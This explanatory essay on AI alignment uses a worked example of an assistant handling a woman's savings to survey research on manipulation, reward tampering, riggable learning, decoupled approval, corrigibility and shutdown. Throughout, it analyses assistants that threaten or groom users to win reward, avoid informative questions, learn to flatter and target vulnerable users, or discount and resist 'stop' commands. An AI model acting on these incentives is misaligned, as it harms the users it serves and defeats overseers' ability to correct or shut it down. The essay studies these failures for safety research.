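Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look for features of manipulation that researchers could measure, and consider whether the AI has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether people are unaware of the influence, and whether it harms them. They think awareness is probably necessary for telling manipulation from persuasion and coercion. An influence Ana knows about is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. The distinction is helpful, but an assistant would have to infer her assent from what she says or does, which her relative could also influence.

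Judging whether a system's influence is harmful requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For a system that recommends posts, one might ask how users' preferences would have changed without it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that "without it" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Users might also have become more polarised without the system, and it isn't obvious that preventing this would harm them. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the comparison, but a tutoring program that orders maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative.

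Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of any change. This bases the judgement on what people want. The researchers concede that it still involves value judgements, since it may be unethical to respect some of the wishes people express.

### Taking the judgement from people

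Even without a definition of pressure, people routinely judge that someone acted out of fear or fell for a trick, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too. They conclude that people who agree must share normative assumptions that didn't come from observation.

A learner could try to learn those assumptions by asking many people to judge described cases. A few simple judgements would rule out many bad explanations. If Ana wants some things more than others, the first degenerate pair is wrong. If she sometimes acts against her own wishes, the second is wrong. If she usually does what she wants, the third is wrong, and so is the pair that reverses the sign of her true preferences. Many strange pairs would remain, but judgements about particular threats and lies would rule out more of them. Armstrong and Mindermann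 hope that a small set of assumptions like these would let a learner infer the rest from data.

The theorem still applies, because people's judgements are also behaviour, and a degenerate pair can explain them as easily as it explains Ana's "yes". The designer has to decide that the learner should treat these judgements as mostly correct. That is also a normative assumption, but it is much easier to write down than a definition of pressure.

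Relying on people's judgements also works only to the extent that people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also affect how people assess their own values. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by describing an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent death rate. A learner could probably rely on people's judgements about threats of violence, but not about the relative who stops paying the rent.

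A worse problem arises if someone has influenced the judges. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that there was some ground for regarding everything a wife did as done under coercion, because the law gave her husband everything she acquired and forced her to live with him. A learner that took its idea of coercion from those laws would have treated her agreement to hand over her savings as freely given. Adding more judges would not have helped if they had all grown up with the same laws.

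The judges are then like the sisters, who may all have faced the same threat. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some custom makes every judge call the relative's behaviour normal, and that otherwise each judge is independently right 90 percent of the time. One judge's statement that Ana was under no pressure is then evidence of 4.8 to 1 in favour of that conclusion, but the same statement from all ten judges is evidence of only 4.1 to 1.

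The learner could discount judgements that the custom had distorted, but it would first need to know which customs distort judgement and which reflect what people value. This is the original question, applied to the judges. Asking people from outside Ana's family or culture would help if they don't share the influence, but they can mistake an unfamiliar obligation for coercion. If Ana's family members freely pool their savings, outsiders might tell the assistant to ignore a "yes" that she means.

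## When the learner itself applies the pressure

So far the pressure on Ana has come from her relative, or from customs that also shaped the people who judge her case. But the assistant can put pressure on her too. It could threaten to lock her account unless she agrees, or ask the same question every evening until she gives in. Armstrong mentions subtler methods, such as saving a question for a moment when the person is tired. In one way this is easier than the earlier cases, because the assistant applied the pressure itself and doesn't have to infer it. The new difficulty is that the assistant may gain something from the threat.

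### Three assistants

Suppose the designers give the assistant 10 points for making a transfer Ana wants, 1 point for correctly leaving her savings alone, and nothing if it gets her wishes wrong. The chance that she wants the transfer is still 30 percent. The assistant can ask her freely or threaten her with T = 6.

The first assistant defines what Ana values as whatever she says. She says "yes" to a free question 31.9 percent of the time and to a threat 96.7 percent of the time, so it expects

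asking: 0.319 × 10 + 0.681 × 1 = 3.9

threatening: 0.967 × 10 + 0.033 × 1 = 9.7

It therefore threatens her, as Armstrong's objection to such rules would predict.

The second assistant treats Ana's preference as a fact that its actions don't change, and it knows how she answers with and without a threat. It does best to follow her answer in both cases, so it expects

asking: 0.3 × 0.953 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.953 × 1 = 3.5

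threatening: 0.3 × 0.9999 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.047 × 1 = 3.0

Making the transfer without consulting her at all would also be worth 3.0, so the threat gains it almost nothing.

The third assistant has the same target as the second, but it reads a "yes" given under its own threat as if Ana had given it freely. This requires two parts that disagree. Its planner correctly predicts that she will probably say "yes" if threatened, while its interpreter will treat that "yes" as strong evidence. On average, the interpreter's probability after a threat will be

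0.967 × 0.896 + 0.033 × 0.021 = 0.87

If the assistant judges its plans by what it will believe afterwards, threatening Ana looks worth 8.7 points and asking her only 3.5.

| Assistant | Expects from asking | Expects from threatening | Average later belief after asking | Average later belief after threatening | Real worth of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: her value is what she says | 3.9 | 9.7 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 3.0 |
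| Second: models its own pressure | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
| Third: ignores its own pressure | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 3.0 |

"Belief" here is the probability that the transfer is what Ana values, and the last column scores each assistant's choice by what she really wants.

The second assistant scores slightly higher with a gentle push (3.56 points at T = 1) than with a free question (3.52). The push makes a willing Ana less likely to say "no" by accident, which loses ten times as many points under this scoring as an accidental "yes". The assistant's beliefs stay accurate throughout. If its designers want it to leave her alone, they have to subtract points for pushing.

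### Why a Bayesian can't plan to change its mind

The second assistant can't use a threat to make itself more confident that Ana wants the transfer. Its beliefs obey a rule called conservation of expected evidence, under which the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals its present one:

P(wants | yes) × P(yes) + P(wants | no) × P(no) = P(wants)

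The rule holds because one product is the probability that she wants the transfer and says "yes", and the other is the probability that she wants it and says "no". These are the only cases in which she wants it, so the products add up to the probability that she wants it. For a threat, the left side is 0.310 × 0.967 + 0.001 × 0.033, which is 0.30.

The third assistant breaks the rule because it can foresee a rise from 0.30 to 0.87. If it trusted the later figure, it should already believe that figure.

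Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, analyse systems with this kind of split between planning and interpreting. One remedy is to use a single set of beliefs for both, which turns the third assistant into the second. They warn that this often takes too much computation, and that engineers find it convenient to build systems from separate components.

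Their other remedy is a test that allows a plan only if the planner expects the interpreter's belief to stay the same on average. Asking Ana without pressure passes because the interpreter's belief is 0.30 beforehand and is expected to average 0.30 afterward. Threatening her fails because the planner expects the average to differ from the starting belief.

The test can also forbid honest questions. Suppose the planner has taken into account that Ana told her sister she would never agree, but the interpreter hasn't. The planner then expects a free question to lower the interpreter's probability from 0.30 to about 0.02, so the test rejects the question. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the plan with a default course of action instead of with the present belief. If the default is to ask a free question, asking one passes the test again.

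### The 2014 dispute

The Bayesian in the 2014 thread claimed that an agent with beliefs about what is valuable can't change the facts about value by controlling the evidence it receives, unless those facts depend on that evidence. The claim is correct for the second assistant. It doesn't cover the first, which treats Ana's answer as determining what she values, or the third, which isn't a consistent Bayesian.

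The exception for facts that depend on the news matters because the assistant might be able to change what Ana wants. Suppose it can groom her with G = 6, as her relative did, and its target is whatever she wants now. Grooming her raises the probability that she wants the transfer to 0.967, so even the second assistant expects about 9.7 points from doing it, as much as the first expects from a threat. It reasons correctly, and it has the same kind of incentive as an assistant that gains by converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Making her earlier preference the target instead would bring back lock-in.

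Another participant in the thread defended Armstrong's approach by considering an AI early in its development. Such a system may have to learn its goals from an input field that the programmers control and the AI can affect. Defining people's true preferences safely enough for the AI to treat them as outside facts would require a much more advanced system. Until then, the participant argued, developers need some other way to stop the AI from tampering with the field.

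The Bayesian was therefore right about how a correctly specified learner behaves, but this doesn't tell us how to build one. The only difference between the second assistant and the third is that the second has the right probabilities for Ana's answers under its own threat. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a learner of this kind can't get those probabilities from its data, because it never observes the preferences themselves. The designer has to supply the probabilities. Designers often assume that people pursue their aims roughly rationally, but this assumption doesn't describe answers that the learner has tampered with.

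### Cake or death

Armstrong's concern in 2014 came from an older puzzle, named after a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. In the *Cake, or death!* version, an agent thinks the right goal is equally likely to be giving people cake or giving them death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can also ask its programmer which goal is right, without penalty.

A naive design scores future actions by the agent's present values. If the agent asks and hears "cake", it will make one cake, which is worth 0.5 by its present values. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which are worth 1.5 by those same values. Asking is worth 1 on average, and causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

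A better design scores each outcome by the goal the agent would have if that outcome happened. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks.

But a harder version of the problem remains when the agent has already worked out that the programmer will answer "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still allows three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question. If cake had been the easier goal, the agent would have been keen to ask, and Armstrong adds that it would have given up some of its score to hear the answer.

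The agent goes wrong because it changes its goal when it hears an answer but not when it predicts one. A reader of *Cake, or death!* suggested that the problem seems to disappear if each possible world specifies what the programmer would say if asked, even if the agent never asks. The answer is then a fact about the world, and predicting it is as good as hearing it. The second assistant treats Ana's preference much the same way.

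Armstrong requires that no action change the expected probability that a given goal is correct. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals, but it isn't quite enough. Suppose an agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. It will be able to make three of one or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which will be easier. It plans to make whichever is easier, for an expected score of 1.5. If a reliable source told it that the right goal is the harder one, it would expect only 1, so it avoids the source. The requirement is still satisfied, because the news wouldn't make either goal more likely on average.

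Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay the same given any further fact, such as "cake is easier". He didn't know how to design an agent that meets this condition in general, and wondered whether it was too strong to be useful.

### Indifference and its cost

Armstrong's more practical proposal compensates the agent for changes to its goal. Suppose a signal tells the agent to replace its goal *u* with a new goal *v*. Its score then becomes

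*v* − E(*v*, if the change happens) + E(*u*, if the change fails)

where E is the score the agent expects. The second term takes away what it expects to earn under the new goal, and the third gives it what it would have earned under the old one. The signal also has to pass through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it for good, so that "if the change fails" refers to something that could happen.

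Before Ana's first assistant consults her, the best it can do is make the transfer, which is worth 3.0 given its uncertainty. If she says "yes", it gets a goal worth 10, so the method subtracts 10 from its score and adds 3.0. If she says "no", it gets a goal worth 1, so the method subtracts 1 and adds 3.0. Its expected score is now 3.0 whatever she answers, so it gains nothing by threatening her.

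An indifferent assistant also gains nothing by asking her honestly. A free question improved the second assistant's decisions by half a point, but the indifferent one wouldn't accept even a small loss to ask it. *Learning values versus indifference* describes this trade-off, in which such an agent has no incentive to manipulate the learning process or to preserve it. The post considers combining compensation with a desire to learn, but the attempt didn't work.

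Armstrong acknowledges another drawback. Before its goal changes, an indifferent agent acts as if that goal will last forever, so it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. For example, Ana's assistant might spend money today that it expects to be guarding tomorrow.

The designers must also specify which changes of goal are legitimate, since the agent should still resist the others. If they count any "yes" from Ana as legitimate, the assistant won't set out to threaten her, but it will have no reason to avoid actions that happen to frighten her into agreeing.

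### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, later turned these ideas into two definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed and gives a probability for each candidate reward function. The process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of actions can't change the reward function it expects to end up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the probabilities come from beliefs about the environment:

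P(reward function | history) = sum over environments of P(reward function | environment) × P(environment | history)

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in but can't affect which reward function is correct there. Ana's second assistant learns this way as long as it can't change her preference. The other two assistants are riggable, since a threat raises their average later beliefs to 0.97 and 0.87.

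The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier and earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor earns 1. How this way of learning is classified depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
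| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the last case the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it can get 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father. It accepts a guaranteed loss under both reward functions to learn the convenient one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice under a suitable relabelling of the reward functions, and that no unriggable process can. Ana's first assistant would accept a penalty of up to 5.8 points for the chance to threaten her.

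Unriggable learning also has problems. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to receive the opposite goal while keeping the same side. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process prevents this, though the two definitions become equivalent on average if the set of possible environments is large enough.

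Armstrong and colleagues also tested the parent example with simple agents in a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent collected the banker's money without asking either of them. It estimated the reward for this plan at 4.9, because without an answer it still gave each career a probability of one half, but the true reward was −0.1. When the mother, but not the father, was certain to say "banker", the agent asked her before collecting the money. This lowered its reward by 0.4 and gave it no new information.

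### Using what would have happened

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an agent that must follow whatever goal is in an envelope. If the goal will be written in an hour, the agent can write it itself. But if the goal is defined as the one that *would have been* written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The agent also couldn't influence goals written before it started, just as an assistant can't influence what Ana said before she had one.

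*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it soon gives everyone a wristband. The remedy is to reward it instead for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough, without having to carry out the checks.

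For Ana's first assistant, the designers could replace "what she says" with "what she would have said if asked freely". Asking her freely would still be worth 3.9 points, but a threat would be worth only about 3.2, because the assistant can learn little about her free answer from her frightened one.

This approach has an advantage over the second assistant's. Everitt and colleagues note that it avoids the need to specify how preferences produce answers. The assistant only has to predict what Ana would say, which it can learn from experience if she behaves consistently. But it is then predicting her answer rather than her preference, so it will be wrong in the 5 percent of cases where her free answer is wrong. It also removes only the assistant's own influence. If her relative has already threatened her, she would still say "yes" out of fear, even when asked politely.

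Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable learner must therefore decide much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as "a parent". This supports the participant in the 2014 thread who worried about early systems, since people will most need to correct those systems.

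### What an uninfluenceable learner may still do

An uninfluenceable learner has no reason to bias what it learns, but it may still treat people badly. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a learner like the second assistant has an incentive only to make people's statements more informative. They warn that it could do so by forcefully interrogating people. The second assistant would likewise pressure the shy Ana from earlier, whose answers were informative only if someone urged her. Urging her is worth about 3.3 points, while a free question is worth no more than the 3.0 points from making the transfer without asking.

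One of those assumptions, that people's statements affect only what the learner knows, often fails in practice. Suppose the bank won't move Ana's money until she says "yes", and the assistant is already 95 percent sure she wants the transfer. Asking her freely scores 9.1 points and threatening her scores 9.5, because a threat prevents an accidental "no" from blocking the transfer. Under this scoring, the second assistant prefers the threat whenever it is more than about 66 percent sure. It is then no longer trying to learn from her answer, and if its model of her is wrong, it may mistake a sincere objection for an accidental "no".

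A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* gives a more extreme case, in which the agent is certain that the right reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change this belief, so its learning is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The definitions protect only the process by which an agent learns its goal, not the people affected by what it does to achieve that goal.

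The post also explains that an agent can learn properly about the wrong thing. In its example, one guard always lies and another always tells the truth. An agent that asks one at random and adopts the answer as its goal has an uninfluenceable learning process, even though it may have asked the liar.

### Asking about something else

If people can judge only what the learner is doing at the time, it can hide bad behaviour by corrupting their judgement. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city run by an AI that uses a website to learn what residents want. The AI discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon it approves all its own actions, including the submissions. If the only feedback is a number rating the current situation, the AI can't tell a good situation from a bad one in which something has corrupted the number.

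They recommend *decoupled* feedback, which gives information about situations other than the one people are in when they give it. At work, for example, Ana could tell the assistant what to do if she says "yes" at home. The assistant can then compare what she says in several places, so a threat in one place no longer affects all the evidence about what she wants there.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a training method in which the agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, which it samples separately. Suppose the assistant asks Ana questions and threatens her equally often while it is learning. When she isn't being threatened, she approves of questions 80 percent of the time and of threats 10 percent of the time, but under threat she approves of anything 96 percent of the time.

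| | Approval of asking | Approval of threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 80% | 96% |
| Feedback on a separately chosen action | 88% | 53% |

With ordinary feedback, the assistant learns to threaten the person giving it. With decoupled feedback, a threat raises approval of whichever action the assistant happens to request feedback on, so threatening gains no particular advantage and the assistant learns to ask instead.

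This depends on what the threat makes her say. Suppose it made her approve of threats 96 percent of the time and of questions only 4 percent. Decoupled approval would then be 42 percent for asking and 53 percent for threatening, so the assistant would learn to threaten her. Everitt and Hutter also doubt that decoupled feedback is always enough on its own, since a learner could keep supplying corrupt data until its idea of a good outcome changed.

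### Measuring a person's power

The methods so far try to keep pressure from distorting the learner's evidence. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to measure the loss of control itself. He measures a person's power by how much outcomes depend on their values. In his example, someone forces a person to order a pizza. The person may like pizza, but they would have had to order it even if they didn't, so getting what they wanted doesn't mean they had any power.

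If the assistant follows Ana's answer, a simple measure of her power is how much more often she says "yes" when she wants the transfer than when she doesn't. The difference is 91 percentage points when she answers freely, 86 under the gentle push that the second assistant slightly preferred, and 5 under threat. An assistant that valued Ana's power highly enough would therefore ask her without pressure, even if pushing her led to slightly better decisions on average.

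Grooming is harder to measure this way. If "her values" means her present ones, the transfer still depends on them after the grooming, so she seems to have lost nothing. If it means the values she had before the grooming, the difference falls to 5 points, as it does under the threat. Harms later corrected his formalism, so these differences only illustrate the idea and aren't his formula.

### Learning from user approval

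Ana's first assistant resembles a chatbot whose developers train it to get approval from its users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to reward language models for positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

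*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports more recent evidence from chatbots in commercial use. Models predicted whether a user would continue a conversation or give it a thumbs-up, and in a small study their scores agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality. But the developers concluded that they shouldn't train the chatbot directly on these predictions, because the chatbot could exploit the models' biases.

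The timing of users' approval biased the predictions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly farewells are common, so training on the predictions encouraged flattery. Users also tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. A chatbot trained this way would have an incentive not to ask people what they want, like the agent in the cake-or-death problem. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

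Like the third assistant, these predictors wrongly treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good reply even when the user's mood or the timing had produced it. The result is strong evidence that approval from real users can reward flattery, but it doesn't show a deployed chatbot targeting vulnerable people the way the models in Williams and Carroll's simulations did.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often models use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy. Another language model, acting as judge, found such tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards them, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics. The study didn't train models on approval, so it doesn't show whether such training raises these rates. But reinforcement learning strengthens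 rewarded behaviour, so if approval is the reward and frightened or guilty users give more of it, a model that already makes some of these appeals would learn to make more.

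## What a wrong model of pressure costs

An assistant that understands how its own threats affect Ana's answers gains almost nothing by threatening her. It needs equally accurate probabilities for how pressure from other people affects her answers, and it can overestimate or underestimate that effect.

Suppose it hears Ana say "yes" to the transfer and has to guess whether her relative threatened her.

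| Chance of a threat (T = 6) that the assistant assumes | Its probability that Ana wants the transfer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.33 |

After a "yes", the probability that she wants the transfer is 0.90 if she was free and 0.31 if he threatened her. Suppose the assistant makes the transfer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure she wants it. If it assumes there are no threats, 69 percent of the transfers it makes after a threatened "yes" will be unwanted. If it assumes a 90 percent chance of a threat, it will refuse the transfer after every free "yes", and 90 percent of those refusals will be wrong.

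Discounting Ana's statement too much is the safer mistake only when she is asking the assistant to do something, such as transfer money, because the money stays where it is and she can ask again. If she is telling the assistant to stop, discounting her statement means it carries on.

### When Ana says "stop"

Suppose the assistant has started moving Ana's savings to a better-paying account in her own name, and is 90 percent sure that this is good for her. Ana says "stop". If nobody has misled her, she objects to 95 percent of bad plans and 5 percent of good ones. But the assistant suspects that someone has lied to her about the new bank, and it assumes that anyone who believed the lie would object to the plan whether it was good or bad. If *m* is the chance that someone has misled her, her "stop" counts against the plan with a likelihood ratio of

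(0.95(1 − *m*) + *m*) / (0.05(1 − *m*) + *m*)

As with a threatened "yes", the ratio has an upper limit, here 1/*m*. Repeating her objections doesn't raise that limit, because one lie would account for all of them.

| *m* before she speaks | Chance the plan is bad, after one "stop" | Upper limit after any number of objections | Chance that someone misled her, after one "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0 |
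| 5% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Suppose the plan gains 1 point if it is good for Ana and loses 4 if it is bad, while stopping scores 0. The assistant should continue as long as the chance that the plan is bad is below 20 percent. A single "stop" won't change its decision if *m* is above about 40 percent, and no number of objections will change it if *m* is above about 44 percent.

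Her objection mostly convinces the assistant that someone has misled her, which makes it less responsive to her next one. If it began with *m* at 50 percent, it now thinks there is an 88 percent chance that she was misled. Suppose she then objects to another plan that it was equally sure of, and it thinks the same person is still misleading her. Her "stop" raises its estimate of the chance that the new plan is bad only from 10 to 11 percent. Greater confidence in the plan also makes the assistant more inclined to think she was misled. With *m* at 5 percent and the assistant 99 percent sure of its plan, one "stop" raises the chance that someone misled her to 47 percent, instead of the 27 percent in the table.

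The assistant has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone has lied to Ana, the assistant is right to keep thinking the plan is good. But if its suspicion is wrong, her objections are the most obvious way for it to find out, and it has already attributed them to the lie.

### Deference that depends on the model

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. The paper considers making an AI uncertain about its goal so that it treats complaints as information, but concludes that this isn't enough. In its example, an AI has to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction, and its programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would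 still resist any attempt to stop it from drugging them. Complaints could change its beliefs about how to satisfy people, but not its goal of maximising their satisfaction.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a more hopeful result from research on assistance games, which include the CIRL setting mentioned earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI uncertain about what a person values can have an incentive to obey a shutdown instruction, provided that the instruction gives it information about what is valuable. Ana's "stop" gives the assistant less of this information as *m* rises. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly warns that such an AI may ignore a shutdown command if the human is likely to choose badly.

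*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI in an assistance game will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the human never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the AI knows what the human has observed. A relative who lies to Ana in private can violate both conditions, since she may then ask for a shutdown that isn't needed and the AI may not know what she was told.

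Carey shows how much harm a mistake in the AI's programming can do. A robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 point to a human, and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. Only the human knows which. In 10 percent of games, the robot has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, because both values are higher than 1. The human therefore loses 50 points in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. The other games are worth at most 2 points each, so the average is negative.

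It doesn't help to let the human order a shutdown before the damage is done, because the faulty robot is sure that carrying on is better. Carey's example uses a faulty reward function, but he points out that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. An exaggerated suspicion that someone is misleading Ana is one such prior.

### Errors about noise and errors about pressure

Some errors in a model of a person are less serious than this. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a human who knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing. If the robot has an accurate model of the human, it does best by inferring what the human wants and acting on that, even if it means disobeying. On average, it then does at least as well as a robot that follows every order, and it does better unless the human never makes mistakes.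 A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over in snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

Milli and colleagues give a robot a wrong idea of how random a human's mistakes are. If the robot acts on whichever preferences would make the human's past orders most probable, the error doesn't change its actions, because it affects only how strong the robot thinks the preferences are, not which action they favour. A robot that also uses a prior is less robust. If it overestimates how careless the human is, it gives the orders too little weight compared with its prior.

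This robustness doesn't extend to pressure. Suppose Ana answers the same question ten times and says "yes" six times. If the assistant assumes she is answering freely and picks the most probable explanation, it concludes that she wants the transfer, however careless it thinks she is, provided it assumes she answers better than chance. But under a threat of T = 3, an unwilling Ana says "yes" half the time and a willing one almost always does. A willing Ana would be very unlikely to refuse four times, so she almost certainly doesn't want the transfer. Overlooking the threat can reverse the conclusion because a threat pushes her answers in one direction, whereas random mistakes are equally likely in both.

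Milli and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot obeyed too rarely and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than blind obedience. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model of what people might want. A more complex model of *pressure* could easily have the opposite effect, because each added influence gives the robot another way to explain an objection without concluding that the plan is bad.

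### When the learner has finished updating

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that defers to people only because it is uncertain has a reason to stop deferring once it has learned what it can. In its example, an AI thinks any of three goals could be right and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers reaching for the shutdown button, it concludes that the right goal is one of the other two.

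Suppose a compromise between those two goals would score 50 points, and humans who know the right goal would score 70 without the AI's help, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the AI could score 100 if it knew the right goal, so it would do even better by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it learns the goal, and then pursuing it. Because the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start. If its way of learning leads it to the wrong goal, it will resist correction just as an AI with a fixed wrong goal would.

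With a detailed model of manipulation, that point could come sooner. If the assistant has already predicted that the relative's lies will make Ana say "stop", it learns nothing when she does.

Stuart Russell, a leading advocate of assistance games, replied to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He objected that the argument describes an AI certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. With a broader prior, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. It would also let people switch it off unless it was already certain what they would decide. Even if the prior left out the true goal, it might include one that gave people 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably much more than they would achieve on their own.

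Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring once it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from what they value. According to the article, the main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

Ana's case suggests that Russell's reply works only if the assistant's model gives her true preferences a reasonable prior probability and also predicts that she would respond differently if she were right. Suppose *m* is 50 percent, and after her first "stop" the assistant shows her good evidence that the new bank is sound. It expects the evidence to persuade 80 percent of people who believed the lie, and expects those people to then answer as if they had never heard it. If Ana still says "stop", the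 chance that the plan is bad rises from 0.17 to 0.46, so the assistant stops. But if it assumed that evidence never persuades people who believe the lie, her second "stop" would make almost no difference.

### A floor on discounting

Designers could instead limit how much the assistant may discount an objection. For example, they could require it to treat every "stop" as evidence of at least 4 to 1 against the plan, which is the weight a "stop" would have if *m* were 20 percent. The chance that the plan is bad would then rise from 0.10 to at least 0.31, and the assistant would stop.

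A floor for objections lets a relative who really has lied to Ana halt a good plan. A floor for requests would be worse. If each "yes" given under threat counted as 4-to-1 evidence that she wants the transfer, the first would raise the probability that she wants it from 0.30 to 0.63, and the second would raise it to 0.87. The relative could get the money by threatening her twice, so a floor makes more sense for objections than for requests.

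Milli and colleagues test a related rule that limits disobedience instead of discounting. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model can explain each one. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one that relied on inference alone when the model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

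This rule protects Ana poorly if her relative is already threatening her during the trial. The assistant would carry out any order he forced her to give, and its model could still pass the check, because a wish to give him money would explain those orders. Carey describes another failure, in which a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It counts every order as correctly predicted, so it passes the trial and goes on doing harm.

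### "Stop" as an instruction

A stricter rule makes the assistant stop whenever Ana tells it to, whatever it believes about her reasons. Carey adds such a rule to his game by programming the robot to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1 point, while a faulty one ignores the first order but obeys the second and earns nothing. The average is 0.9 points, even though the sign error remains.

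In Ana's case, obeying every "stop" earns 0.84 points on average if nobody has misled her, while ignoring her earns 0.50. If there is a 90 percent chance that someone has misled her, obeying earns only 0.08, which gives up most of the plan's value. But abandoning a good plan loses at most 1 point, while continuing a bad one loses 4. If the assistant is overconfident and half of its plans are bad, obeying her still earns 0.38 points on average when nobody has misled her, while ignoring her loses 1.5.

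That advantage exists only when stopping is safe. If the assistant is blocking the relative's attempts to empty Ana's account, and he forces her to say "stop", obeying her lets him take the money. The designers would have to decide in advance which of the assistant's activities Ana can end with a single word.

The assistant can still reason about her statement under this rule. It can stop moving the money, tell her that it suspects someone has lied to her, and ask whether she wants to continue. Its model of pressure then affects what it says to her, but not whether it obeys.

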